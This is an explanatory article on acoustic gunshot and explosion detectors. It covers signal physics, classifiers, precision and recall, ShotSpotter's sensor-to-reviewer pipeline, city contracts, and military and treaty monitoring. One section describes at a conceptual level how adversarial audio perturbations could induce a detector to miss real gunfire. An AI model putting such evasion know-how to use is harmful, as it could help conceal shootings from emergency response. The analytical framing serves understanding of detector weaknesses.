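# Acoustic Detection of Gunfire and Explosions and the Risk of an Induced Miss

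## What do these detectors listen for, and what counts as a miss?

An acoustic gunshot detector uses microphones and software to report when, and often where, someone fires a gun. Similar systems report explosions. The software is a form of audio event detection, which finds and labels sounds other than speech, such as gunshots, sirens or breaking glass. City police are the best-known users. ShotSpotter, a commercial service with sensors across urban neighbourhoods, has operated for nearly thirty years and is the most widely deployed system of its kind, according to *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026). Armies mount detectors on vehicles to find snipers, building owners install them indoors, and engineers have built versions for wildlife reserves where poaching is a problem. The International Monitoring System uses a worldwide network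 of low-frequency sound stations to detect explosions above a kiloton.

An alert is a report of probable gunfire that the system sends to its users. A miss is real gunfire or a real explosion for which the system sends no correct alert. Most misses have ordinary causes, such as distance or traffic noise. An induced miss is one that someone causes deliberately by altering the sound that reaches the system.

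### The sound of a shot

When a gun fires, a confined charge drives the bullet out of the barrel, and hot gas bursts out with it. The pressure pulse from this gas, called the muzzle blast, travels outward at the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second at 20 °C. Maher's *Summary of Gun Shot Acoustics* (2006) gives its duration as 3 to 5 milliseconds, while Maher's *Acoustical Characterization of Gunshots* (2007) gives it as less than 3 milliseconds.

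A bullet that flies faster than sound adds a second pulse. A cone-shaped shock wave trails behind it, and the angle θ between the cone and the bullet's path depends on the Mach number M, which is the bullet's speed V divided by the speed of sound c:

θ = arcsin(1/M), where M = V/c

A bullet travelling faster than sound makes a cone-shaped shock wave, and the cone is narrower for faster bullets. At the microphone, the pressure jumps, falls below its normal level, then jumps back, forming an N-shaped pulse that lasts less than 200 microseconds for a typical bullet. A bullet slower than sound makes no shock wave, so the muzzle blast is the only strong signal.

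Maher recorded a rifle on a firing range to measure the timing of these pulses. The bullet left at 831.5 metres per second on a cold day, which gives a Mach number of 2.54 and a cone angle of about 23 degrees, and it passed 3.7 metres from the nearer of two microphones. The shock wave arrived first. Its echo off the ground followed 2.2 milliseconds later, the muzzle blast arrived 4.4 milliseconds after the shock wave, and the ground echo of the blast came 1.8 milliseconds after that. The four pulses arrived within a little over 6 milliseconds, and each interval was within 4% of the value predicted from simple geometry.

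That was open ground at a range of a few metres. In a street, walls add many more echoes, and what the microphone records is roughly

y(t) = (s ∗ h)(t) + n(t)

where s is the sound of the gun, h is the pattern of echoes that the place imposes, n is background noise, and the star stands for convolution, the operation that lays a scaled and delayed copy of s on top of itself for every echo. In strongly echoing places the recording typically carries more information about the surroundings than about the gun, as Maher warns. Weather matters too. Wind and layers of warm and cold air can change the received level by 20 decibels or more over a few hundred metres, a factor of ten in sound pressure. Two microphones in one city can therefore receive quite different sounds from the same shot.

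### Explosions, fireworks and plastic bags

Explosions also begin with a sudden jump in pressure, but larger charges produce lower-pitched sound. *Explosion Detection Using Smartphones* (Takazawa, Popenhagen and colleagues, 2024) gives a peak frequency of around 63 hertz for one kilogram of TNT and around 6.3 hertz for one ton. Human hearing fades out near 20 hertz, and sound below that limit, called infrasound, can travel vast distances. Ordinary microphones respond weakly to infrasound, which is one reason explosion monitoring often relies on special sensors.

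Fireworks, backfires and construction work resemble gunfire because they all make loud sounds with a steep onset. Fireworks are small explosions. A backfire is fuel igniting in a car's intake or exhaust, which pushes out an abrupt pulse of gas. Construction work produces a similar pulse when a hammer or a dropped load strikes something hard. Distance and echoes blur much of the fine structure that might have distinguished these sounds. Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, add that the muzzle blast is so brief that it gives a classifier little information.

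Researchers therefore deliberately include such sounds in their training data. The dataset in *Sound Event Recognition in a Smart City Surveillance Context* (2019) has separate classes for gunshots, explosions and sirens, and a fourth "casual" class of fireworks, thunderstorms, hammering and other sounds likely to cause confusion. In *Measurements, Analysis, Classification, and Detection of Gunshot and Gunshot-like Sounds*, Singh and Zhuang (2022) tried to measure how closely other sounds resemble gunshots. They collected 250 clips in each of ten classes, described every clip by features of its frequency spectrum, and compared the class averages on two of the features that mattered most to their classifier. A bursting plastic bag was closest to a gunshot, followed by a door knock, a door slam and a car backfire. Averages on two features are a crude measure, and a different pair might well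 change the order.

### Detecting, classifying, locating, alerting

"Detection" covers at least four tasks, and a system can do well at one and badly at the next. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes an anti-poaching prototype that treats them separately.

Each unit of the prototype first looks for an impulse, meaning any sudden rise in sound power. In a one-minute recording made 248 metres from the source, this step found all 32 sounds and added one false trigger. A small neural network then classifies the impulse as gunshot or other. In a final test on 278 events, it recognised 113 of 138 gunshots and missed 25, and it also labelled 17 of 140 other sounds as gunfire. To locate the source, each unit calculates a direction from the slightly different moments at which its six microphones receive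 the sound, and a central computer combines the directions from several units. The average error was below 6.5 metres over an area of 25,000 square metres. The system then reports the position to the authorities. Wang and colleagues used recorded gunshots, which a loudspeaker played in the field trials, and left tests with live fire for later.

The same prototype found every impulse in one test and missed 18% of the gunshots in another, so any quoted detection rate needs to come with the task it describes.

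City networks follow similar steps, except that they locate a shot by multilateration (comparing arrival times at several sensors) and may have a person listen to the recording before sending an alert. A real shot can be lost at any step. If three successive steps pass 95%, 90% and 95% of real gunfire, and their failures are independent, about 81% of it reaches the police.

### From a recording to a score

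The classifying step is the one that most attack research concerns. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, 48,000 per second in the prototype just described. Most current classifiers do not work on that list directly. The software cuts it into short slices, measures how much energy each slice holds at each frequency, and sets the slices side by side. This gives a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and energy as brightness. Many systems also stretch the frequency axis to imitate human hearing, by way of the mel scale:

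m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

with f in hertz. The formula gives low frequencies more room than high ones.

A convolutional neural network, which engineers developed largely for images, then slides small filters over the picture. Early filters respond to simple patterns, such as the sharp vertical edge that a bang produces, and later layers combine these patterns. The last layer produces one score for each class, and a function called softmax scales the scores to add up to one. The scores look like probabilities, but events that score 0.7 for gunfire may not turn out to be gunfire seven times in ten. Finally, the detector either picks the class with the highest score or reports gunfire whenever the gunfire score passes a fixed threshold.

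Takazawa and colleagues retrained the final part of YAMNet, a Google network that sorts sound into 521 classes, to tell explosions from ambient noise and other sounds, using smartphone recordings of 70 real detonations. In testing, the network missed an explosion in the 10-kilogram range recorded by a phone some 11 kilometres away, scoring it 0.304 for "explosion" and 0.696 for "ambient". Nearly all the energy in that recording was below 100 hertz, and YAMNet discards everything below 125 hertz. A second network covered the low frequencies, but the combined system reports an explosion only when both networks detect one, so it would have missed this explosion whatever the second network's result. The researchers chose that rule to limit false alarms, and the combined system still recognised more than 96% of the explosions in the test set.

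The evidence on whether spectrograms work better than raw audio is mixed. *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* cites consistent findings in favour of spectrograms. In *Independent Channel Residual Convolutional Network for Gunshot Detection*, Bajzik, Prinosil and colleagues (2022) found almost no difference on test clips from the collections they had trained on. On the soundtrack of an action film, however, their best model, which used a spectrogram and two other pictures of the sound, did far better than the raw-audio model. They suspect that their raw-audio network was too small, so the comparison is not quite fair.

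### Counting the errors

Suppose a city has 100 shootings and 1,000 other bangs in some period. A system can be wrong in two ways: it can miss a shooting, or it can raise a false alarm, an alert for a sound that was not gunfire. Recall is the share of real events that the system reports, and precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events:

recall = reported shootings / all shootings

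precision = reported shootings / all alerts

The table uses invented figures for one classifier at three settings of its threshold.

| Threshold | Shootings reported | Shootings missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 200 | 97% | 33% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 50 | 90% | 64% |
| High | 75 | 25 | 10 | 75% | 88% |

All the rows use the same classifier with different thresholds. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed shootings. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better sound. Overall accuracy, the share of all sounds that the system labels correctly, is a poor guide because a system that never sent an alert would still label 1,000 of the 1,100 bangs correctly, or 91%.

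Precision also depends on how many other bangs occur in the neighbourhood. If the same city had 10,000 of them, as it might around a holiday with fireworks, false alarms at the middle threshold would rise from 50 to 500 and precision would fall from 64% to 15%, while recall would stay at 90%. Published tests often contain about as many gunshots as other sounds, which makes precision higher than it would be where other bangs far outnumber shots. Wang and colleagues report a recall of 82% and a precision of 87% on their nearly balanced test. With the same error rates and ten other bangs for every shot, precision would be about 40%.

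Confusing recall with precision leads to bad arguments about misses. Gurny and Quinn, who work for a company in this field, write that independent investigations put ShotSpotter's "true positive rate" at 13%, with 80 to 92% of its alerts not confirmed as shootings. True positive rate normally means recall, but the 13% seems to be the share of alerts for which police found evidence such as casings, a victim, damage or a witness. That share doesn't measure how many shootings the system missed. It isn't quite precision either, because some gunfire leaves no trace that police find.

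Setting the threshold means weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses. *Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events* stresses the harm done when a false alarm sends officers to a burst plastic bag while an emergency elsewhere needs them. Bajzik and colleagues also want false alarms to be as rare as possible, and estimate that a threshold set that way would miss about 10% of the gunshots in their test clips. Complaints probably push the threshold up more readily than down, because users notice a false alarm when they arrive and find nothing, but a miss goes unnoticed unless a caller, a hospital or a victim reports the shooting.

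A detector's score on test clips can greatly overstate how well it works on other material, as the film soundtrack shows. Bajzik and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision in one number and is high only if both are. Their preferred model scored 98% on the test clips and 44% on the film, where it recognised 59% of the segments with gunfire. A variant with a different input picture caught 98% of those segments but also flagged about nine in ten of the segments without gunfire. A film mix, with its music and added effects, differs from street sound, and the preferred model raised no false alarms on a few hours of city recordings. Nobody tampered with the sound in any of these tests, so the drop came from the change of material alone.

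### Changes chosen to cause an error

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that somebody has chosen so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Write x for the recording, f(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to it and δ for the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In an induced miss, the detector labels the original recording x as "gunshot", but labels the altered recording x + δ as anything else. The second condition limits the size of the change δ, for instance its largest value at any instant or its loudness compared with the original. Without a limit, one could trivially cause a miss by replacing the recording with silence. The limit also makes results comparable, because causing a miss with a barely audible change is a different finding from causing one with a change as loud as the shot.

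An attacker searches for a δ that pushes the classifier's score the wrong way, which random noise seldom does. A classifier may therefore cope with a good deal of random hiss and still fail on a weaker δ.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model and its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the score. In a black-box setting, the model's internals are hidden, so the attacker may be able to submit sounds and observe the answers, or may have to prepare the change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. White-box results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they assume access that an outsider would not normally have to a commercial detector.

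It also matters where the change enters. In a digital test the researcher adds δ directly to the file, and the classifier receives exactly x + δ. In an over-the-air test the sound travels through a real space to a microphone, which records something closer to

y = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ + n

The gunshot and the added sound now each pick up their own echoes (h₁ and h₂) and mix with background noise n, so a perturbation that works in a file may fail over the air. Digital tests are therefore weaker evidence about physical detectors than over-the-air tests, and over-the-air tests that play a recorded shot through a loudspeaker are weaker evidence than tests with a real gun.

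### Same silence, different causes

The distant explosion that YAMNet scored as ambient was an ordinary miss, because the signal had lost most of what the model could use and nothing else interfered. Incidental noise, which nobody makes in order to hide a shot, causes another kind of miss. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection (2025)* deals with military detectors mounted on vehicles, where noise from the engine and other sources often significantly lowers the detection rate for muzzle blasts and raises the number of false alarms.

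An induced miss occurs when someone alters the sound to prevent an alert. Cutting a cable or jamming a data link can also prevent an alert, but those are attacks on equipment and have little to do with how a classifier works. In practice, it is harder to distinguish an induced miss from one caused by incidental noise. In both cases, the system's records show no alert where there should have been one, and the audio, if anyone kept it, may not reveal whether a loud noise near a shooting was there by accident.

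Ordinary misses and noise depend on distance, weather and traffic, so a large enough sample of known shootings gives a fair estimate of how often they happen. But an attacker chooses the event, so a recall of 90% measured on shots that nobody tried to conceal doesn't limit how often a deliberate attempt to cause a miss would succeed.

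## How does a city network turn a sound into a police alert?

ShotSpotter belongs to SoundThinking, a Californian company that was itself called ShotSpotter until 2023. A shot must pass checks by the sensors, the central software and an employee who listens to the recording before police receive an alert.

Most of what is public about these stages comes from the company. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account, and all eight authors worked for the company and held a stake in it. They tested the system with real guns at secured sites, and nobody tried to interfere with the sound, so the errors they describe were not deliberately induced.

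### At the sensor

Suppose somebody fires a pistol outdoors in the covered area. Each nearby sensor is a small computer with a microphone, a GPS receiver and a mobile data link. The receiver fixes the sensor's position and synchronizes its clock with the others. Software on the sensor searches the audio for a steep jump in level and records when it occurs. The start of the sound matters most because sound that takes the shortest path arrives before any echo, and echoes can keep arriving for several seconds.

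The sensor then measures the pulse's power, its shape over time and its mix of frequencies, and sends these figures to the central system without the audio. The sensor deletes the full-quality recording and keeps a reduced copy for 30 hours.

The system can miss a real shot at this stage. According to SoundThinking's *Disclaimer*, an undated notice about the limits of the service, buildings, hills, foliage, traffic and construction noise can mask, muffle or block a shot. They can also distort the sound so much that the sensor no longer treats it as an impulse. In either case the sensor sends nothing, so the central software and the reviewer have nothing to assess. The stored copy might still reveal the shot, but only if somebody learns of the shooting and asks for the audio before the 30 hours run out.

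The company keeps the sensors' addresses out of its published data. Calhoun and colleagues explain that courts also routinely remove them from trial records because people might retaliate against the property owners.

### Locating the shot from time differences

Multilateration locates a gunshot from the differences between the times its sound reaches different sensors. It uses differences because no sensor records when the gun went off, so a single arrival time does not give a distance. Company documents also call the method "triangulation" or "trilateration", though strictly triangulation uses angles and trilateration uses distances.

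In this example, a shot is fired at the centre of a map, with four sensors around it. The positions are invented, and sound travels at 343 metres per second.

| Sensor | Metres east, metres north | Distance from shot | Travel time | Delay after sensor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 0 | 200 m | 0.583 s | – |
| B | 0, 300 | 300 m | 0.875 s | 0.292 s |
| C | −270, −360 | 450 m | 1.312 s | 0.729 s |
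| D | −350, 0 | 350 m | 1.020 s | 0.437 s |

The sound reaches B 0.292 seconds after it reaches A. Sound covers 100 metres in that time, so the gun was 100 metres closer to A than to B. Many points on the map satisfy this condition, and together they form a curve, one arm of a hyperbola:

|p − s_B| − |p − s_A| = c · (t_B − t_A)

Here p is the unknown position of the gun, s_A and s_B are the positions of the sensors, t_A and t_B are the arrival times, and c is the speed of sound. The delay of 0.729 seconds between A and C means that the gun was 250 metres closer to A than to C, which gives a second curve. The two curves cross at the centre of the map, where the gun was. Three sensors are therefore enough to locate a shot on a flat map if all three times are right, but in some layouts the curves cross twice, and more information is needed to tell which crossing is the gun's position.

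Measurements always contain small errors, so the curves from four or more sensors don't all meet at one point. The software then searches for the position p and the firing time t₀ that fit all the arrival times best, for example by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ ( |p − s_i| − c · (t_i − t₀) )²

Each term compares the distance from p to a sensor with the distance sound would have covered between the firing time and its arrival at that sensor. Calhoun and colleagues compared four algorithms for this problem and found that they gave similar results. British, French and Canadian forces were already using arrival times to locate enemy artillery in the First World War.

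Clock errors hardly affect the result. In a test with artificial impulses, the sensors' timing varied by about a tenth of a millisecond, and sound travels only 3 or 4 centimetres in that time. Temperature matters more, because it changes the speed of sound:

c = 20.03 · √(T + 273.15)

with T in degrees Celsius. At −1 °C the speed is about 330 metres per second. Software that still assumed 343 would turn a path difference of 250 metres into one of nearly 260. Weather stations at airports supply temperatures that are accurate enough to correct for this. Their wind readings are a rougher guide, because wind varies from street to street.

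### Echoes and blocked paths

The larger errors come from the sound's route. Suppose a building blocks the direct sound to sensor C, which picks up only an echo that has travelled 60 metres further. The delay at C grows from 0.729 to 0.904 seconds. The curves for A, B and C still cross neatly, but about 36 metres from the gun, and the error can't be detected from the three arrival times alone.

The delay at sensor D shows that the position is false. Sound from there would reach D about 0.59 seconds after A, but the measured delay is 0.44 seconds. With four sensors, the software can detect an error but can't tell which sensor caused it. With five or more, it can look for the largest group of arrival times that agree and discard the rest.

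This works because each sensor has different walls around it and so receives a different pattern of echoes. In an example from Calhoun and colleagues, five sensors recorded three pistol shots from distances of 79 to 775 metres. Three of the sensors picked up strong echoes, but only the first pulse of each shot fitted a straight path to all five. The example also shows that distance is a poor guide to loudness in a built-up area.

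Sound rarely travels in a straight line through a city. From street level, it typically bends over the nearest roof and travels straight from there, which adds so little distance that the network can ignore the detour. Reflection off a large building can add much more. When several shots are fired in quick succession, the software must also avoid combining a pulse from one shot with a pulse from the next. Calhoun and colleagues do not reveal the routines that choose which pulses belong together, but they published the routines' output and some of the audio, so outsiders can check the locations for their test.

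That test took place in Pittsburgh in December 2018. Police officers fired 324 rounds from three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places, some singly and some in bursts of three. If each burst is counted as one incident, the network detected every incident and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres of the surveyed position. At one site it missed 3 of the 36 individual rounds. The conditions were favourable, with still air, bare trees and an unusually dense set of sensors. The network was much worse at estimating height, with a typical error of about 18 metres, so it could not have identified which floor of a building a shot came from.

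The researchers then repeated the calculation with random subsets of the sensors. With six sensors, it located 96.3% of incidents to within 15 metres, and adding more improved the result only slightly. All the subsets came from sensors that surrounded the gun and had already detected the shots. The simulation therefore shows how many good arrival times are needed for an accurate location, but gives little indication of how often sensors will record that many on a noisy street or a windy night.

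Extra sensors also make up for those that pick up nothing usable. Suppose each sensor in range has a 60% chance of registering a shot clearly, independently of the others. At least three will register it 68% of the time if five are in range, and 99% of the time if ten are. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a hill, a strong wind or a noisy road can affect several neighbouring sensors at once.

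If too few sensors register a shot, the network can't locate it and sends no alert. If an echo passes the consistency check, the network may send an alert that directs officers to the wrong place.

### The software filter

Once the system has located the sound, it fetches a short recording from sensors that picked it up. It then combines 19 small panels into one picture. Some panels show the waveform or, like a spectrogram, how the energy is spread over frequency and time. Others describe the whole incident, including which sensors took part, how the measurements change with distance and where the network recently recorded other incidents nearby.

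A neural network called ResNet, originally designed to recognise objects in photographs, classifies the picture. The system makes a separate picture for each of two sensors and combines the two results in a way that keeps misses low, so a misleading recording at one sensor does not necessarily decide the outcome.

Because the ShotSpotter classifier also receives panels about recent incidents, the same bang could in principle get a different score in another neighbourhood, or on the same street after a quiet month. The panels also make the classifier hard to compare with the research models described earlier, most of which receive only the sound.

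Human reviewers labelled the field recordings used to train the network. For the vast majority, there was no independent proof, such as shell casings or video, and Calhoun and colleagues expect that some of the labels are wrong. Occasional mistakes may do little harm in a large collection, but consistent ones are worse. If reviewers regularly mistook one kind of real gunfire for fireworks, the software would learn to do the same, and a test against the reviewers' own labels would not reveal the fault.

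At this stage the system misses a real shot if it classifies the picture as something else, such as a firework or construction noise, even if the sensors worked perfectly and the location is exact. Calhoun and colleagues list what the picture contains but don't fully explain how to make it, and they did not release the trained network or its training recordings. An outside researcher could build a similar classifier but couldn't be sure that it makes the same mistakes.

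### The human reviewer

In the early 2010s ShotSpotter set up a review centre, which now runs day and night (ShotSpotter, 2021). Reviewers there decide whether each incident the software passes on is gunfire. If a reviewer accepts an incident, the system sends the police an alert. If the reviewer rejects it, the police receive nothing, just as when no sensor picks up a shot.

Reviewers can add details, for instance that there seem to be several shooters or that someone fired a fully automatic weapon. The alert appears on a screen in the emergency call centre or on an officer's phone or laptop, and it includes the location, the number of rounds and the recording. If officers arrive late or find nothing, the system has still reported the shot.

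The company promises an alert within 60 seconds of the shot. *Police Technology*, an overview from the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, gives a maximum of 45 seconds. According to Calhoun and colleagues, city networks need 10 to 15 seconds to locate gunfire, which leaves well under a minute for classification and the reviewer's decision together.

Human reviewers can remove false alarms from fireworks, backfires and helicopters, as ICJIA notes. But they can also dismiss a real gunshot. Distance and echoes blur the same details for a reviewer as for a classifier, and the reviewer has to decide quickly.

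It is less clear how often reviewers can correct the software when it rejects a real shot. ShotSpotter says its reviewers work on incidents that the classifier provides, which suggests that many rejected sounds never reach them. But court cases show that a rejection can be reversed. In Rochester, New York, the system first labelled sounds from a police shooting as a helicopter, and the company later relabelled them as gunfire on police instructions. In a Chicago murder case, an employee changed a label from firework to gunfire about a minute after the software assigned it. A judge in Rochester described the ShotSpotter evidence as flawed, and prosecutors in Chicago withdrew theirs when the defence asked for a hearing on the method.

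Associated Press reporters reviewed a confidential operations document indicating that people overrode 10% of the software's decisions. The figure doesn't show how many of these changes turned a rejected sound into an alert and how many did the opposite, which is the only kind of change that can cause a miss. As long as the company keeps such documents confidential, outsiders can't properly check what reviewers are supposed to do when a recording is ambiguous.

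### Other suppliers

Cities can also buy gunshot detection from ShotSpotter's competitors, including EAGL and Flock Safety, which is better known for its number-plate cameras. Detroit received three bids for its next system, from SoundThinking, Motorola Solutions and a firm that Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* calls Eagle Protection Agency.

Phoenix uses FireFLY, a system from Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. Like ShotSpotter, it detects and locates gunfire and uses machine learning to classify sounds that resemble gunshots. But FireFLY gives police the audio in near-real time so that they can listen for themselves, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). If the alert and the audio arrive together, no outside reviewer can dismiss a real shot beforehand, though an officer who mistakes it for a firework may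 still decide not to go.

The two systems are also sold on different terms. ShotSpotter customers pay an annual subscription that covers the reviewers, technical support and reports for use in court. The Phoenix police own their 291 FireFLY sensors but pay a subscription to keep using them. They move 25 of the sensors as needed and have concentrated the rest along two avenues.

### Where the systems are and who pays

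ShotSpotter had over 170 customers at the start of 2026 and covered more than 1,100 square miles, or about 2,850 square kilometres, according to SoundThinking's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). The customers include county sheriffs and universities, so the number of cities is somewhat lower. ShotSpotter's annual recurring revenue was $67.6 million at the end of 2025, an average of roughly $400,000 per customer, or about $61,000 per square mile.

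Police departments usually ask for the service, and elected councils approve the money. In Detroit, the police wanted a nine-month extension while the city considers the three bids, and the council approved it by five votes to four on 30 June 2026, as WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports. Council President James Tate, who had supported ShotSpotter in the past, voted against the extension because of its price and said the company had refused to renegotiate. Another member wanted better data on whether the system works. The call for bids also includes plans to cover two more police precincts, so the city may get a larger network from a different supplier.

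The Phoenix council approved the FireFLY renewal by a much wider margin, eight votes to one, in 2026, and the money buys no additional sensors.

Denver's police department announced that it will phase out ShotSpotter, which it has used since 2015, as the current contract expires, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). The department will start in the areas with the fewest alerts and keep most sensors running for the rest of the year. It then plans a new round of bidding, and its chief has spoken of using "the most advanced and flexible gunshot detection technologies", so the department may adopt another detector.

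Chicago, which had provided 18% of SoundThinking's revenue in 2020, stopped using the company's ShotSpotter system in 2024. In its 2025 accounts, SoundThinking linked a fall in its revenue retention rate, from 105% to 99%, to the lost contract. ShotSpotter also went live in ten new cities and at two universities that year, and the company's total recurring revenue barely changed. In November 2025, the financial data service Fintool reported that SoundThinking was taking part in a new Chicago tender for gunshot detection, though Fintool's summaries are a weaker source than the company's own filings.

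Many smaller customers have renewed with less publicity. In July 2026, SoundThinking (2026) announced a five-year renewal with Albuquerque and three-year renewals with Worcester, Massachusetts; Peoria, Illinois; and two counties in the South. Fayetteville, North Carolina, extended its service to 2029 in its city budget. The company values these renewals at over $23 million, but that total includes a Massachusetts State Police contract for a different product, so it can't be used to calculate the price of gunshot detection.

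| City | System | Latest decision | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | ShotSpotter | Extended to the end of March 2027 | $2.1 million | WRGA |
| Phoenix | FireFLY | Renewed for five years | Up to $6.1 million | Buchanan |
| Denver | ShotSpotter | Phase-out by the end of 2026 | $4.7 million for the contract approved in 2021 | CBS News |
| Albuquerque | ShotSpotter | Renewed for five years, covering 42 square miles | No separate figure | SoundThinking |

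Detroit's extension costs the equivalent of $2.8 million a year, and the Phoenix contract at most $1.2 million. The two sums are hard to compare because the areas differ in size and only the ShotSpotter price includes the company's reviewers.

Sensors can stay on after a contract ends. *ShotSpotter may not shut down after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026) reported that the system in New Bedford, Massachusetts, was still active in August 2026 although the contract had expired, and that the city was in new talks with the system's owner.

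SoundThinking is likely to change owners. On 29 September 2026 it announced that Transom Capital Group, a Californian private equity firm, had agreed to buy it for up to about $159 million (Barbarino, 2026, *Kirkland, Cooley Steer Transom's SoundThinking Take-Private*).

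## How do explosion, military, indoor and home detectors differ?

ShotSpotter spreads single microphones across a neighbourhood and has a person make the final decision. Detectors for mortars, nuclear tests, snipers, school corridors and burglaries use different sensors and rules, so a weakness in one need not exist in another. For instance, a change to the sound that misleads a neural network has no obvious equivalent for a device that only compares arrival times. Nobody tried to cause a miss in the field trials of these systems, so the trials measured ordinary errors.

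### Mortars and roadside bombs

In 2004 the US Army Research Laboratory built a detector called UTAMS (Unattended Transient Acoustic MASINT System, where MASINT means "measurement and signature intelligence") and rushed it to Iraq, where insurgents were firing mortars at military bases. *Some Recent Sensor-Related Army Critical Technology Events* (Ratches, Chait and Lyons, 2013) traces it to infrasound sensors that the laboratory sent to Korea in 2001 to watch the border zone without emitting signals. Those sensors suited artillery, which they detect at about 8 to 10 hertz. Mortars produce sound nearer 100 hertz, so UTAMS covers 20 to 500 hertz. Forces in Iraq asked for it because their radars could not detect mortars, and it turned out to detect roadside bombs as well.

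UTAMS works with bearings. Each array has four microphones about a metre from its centre, arranged as a tetrahedron. A distant sound crosses the array as a nearly flat wave, and the delay between two microphones depends on the direction it comes from:

τ = (d / c) · cos θ

Here d is the distance between the microphones, c is the speed of sound, and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction of the source. A single delay is consistent with a cone of possible directions. The delays among four microphones that do not all lie in one plane narrow these to one direction.

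A bearing gives no distance, so UTAMS needs several arrays. Tran-Luu, in *Night Vision Acoustic Array (NVAA)* (2020), describes four arrays at the corners of a square roughly a kilometre on each side. Each array sends its bearing to a central computer, which calculates where the bearing lines cross.

Suppose array B stands 1,000 metres east of array A, and a mortar fires from a point 2,000 metres east and 3,000 metres north of A. The mortar's bearing is 33.7 degrees east of north from A and 18.4 degrees from B. A one-degree error in A's bearing can move the point where the two lines cross by about 225 metres, because the lines meet at a narrow angle. A city network usually has sensors on all sides of the gun, but a military base has to locate weapons outside its perimeter.

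Each array's orientation must therefore be measured precisely. A second version, designed in 2006, uses two GPS sensors and can determine its orientation to within one degree after several hours. Wind and temperature cause errors that alignment can't remove. Acoustics Today's *Acoustic Systems for Defense* (2019) describes trials in which they scattered the estimated positions when two arrays located 206 rounds of howitzer fire. The article also credits UTAMS with "effectively shutting down" insurgents' mortar fire, but gives no figures for that.

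A mortar makes one bang where it is fired and another where the shell lands, so even an exact position doesn't show which of the two happened there. *Integration of launch/impact discrimination algorithm with the UTAMS platform*, a 2008 paper, describes an extra step that tells them apart, partly by the sound of supersonic shrapnel. UTAMS can therefore detect and locate an event correctly but still give soldiers the wrong idea of what it was.

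From 2009, UTAMS also pointed cameras on tethered balloons towards suspicious sounds. Another version put eight microphones on a balloon about 915 metres up, where the signal stands out better from the noise. SONUS, a British Army system, also combines several sensors to locate the firing point and the point of impact. Electronics360 reports that soldiers can set it up in under three minutes.

### A detector without a gunshot classifier

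Tran-Luu's own subject is a handheld prototype with eight microphones. It is meant to alert a forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for artillery, to gunfire and explosions outside the observer's field of view. After filtering out steady noise such as engines, the device checks whether all its microphones are receiving the same signal. For two microphones, the usual measure at a given frequency is

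C = |⟨u, v⟩|² / (‖u‖² ‖v‖²)

where u and v hold the strength and phase of that frequency at each microphone over several short slices of time. C never exceeds 1, and reaches it only if one list is a scaled copy of the other. Unrelated noise at the two microphones gives a low value. Tran-Luu extends the idea to all the microphones at once, which lowers the background level and makes a real pulse stand out more clearly.

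This rule does not require the sound to resemble a gunshot. A hand clap can satisfy it, and one of the report's demonstrations uses one. The observer then turns towards the sound and looks through a telescopic sight.

The prototype can still miss a shot. After finding a matching signal, it fits the delays to a flat wave and discards the event if the fit implies an impossible speed of sound. Echoes can cause such a fit. The first version of the software cannot report a sound without a direction, so it drops a real shot it has detected if it cannot determine the direction.

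### Explosions thousands of kilometres away

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System to check compliance. The system will have 60 infrasound stations in 35 countries when complete, and 53 had been certified for use by 2022.

According to CTBTO's *Infrasound monitoring*, each station has an array of at least four microbarometers, which measure tiny changes in air pressure. The array is typically 1 to 3 kilometres across. Wind is the main nuisance, so each microbarometer is connected by pipes to many inlets. An infrasound wave at 0.1 hertz is more than 3 kilometres long, so it reaches all the inlets almost together. Pressure changes from gusts differ between inlets and partly cancel out.

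Software at a data centre in Vienna looks for signals at each station and then tries to combine them into events, also using data from seismic stations and underwater sound sensors. Analysts review the resulting list. In 2019 the target for publishing the reviewed list was ten days, falling to 48 hours if the treaty comes into force, while a ShotSpotter reviewer has less than a minute.

The network detected the explosion in Beirut's harbour on 4 August 2020 from thousands of kilometres away, but only hours after it happened. Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues (2021), in *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion*, found signals at five infrasound stations. The nearest was in Tunisia, about 2,400 kilometres from Beirut, and the farthest in Cape Verde, about 6,200 kilometres away. At roughly 0.3 kilometres per second, the sound took more than two hours to reach Tunisia and nearly six to reach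 Cape Verde.

Most stations did not detect the explosion, largely because of wind in the upper atmosphere. Infrasound travels far when layers about 50 kilometres up bend it back to the ground, which happens efficiently if

(c₅₀ + w) / c₀ ≥ 1

where c₅₀ is the speed of sound at that height, w is the wind speed towards the station and c₀ is the speed of sound at the ground. If c₅₀ is 330 metres per second and c₀ is 343, the wind must blow towards the station at 13 metres per second or more. In August the high winds blew from the east, which favoured stations to the west of Beirut. Stations where the ratio was below 0.98 detected nothing.

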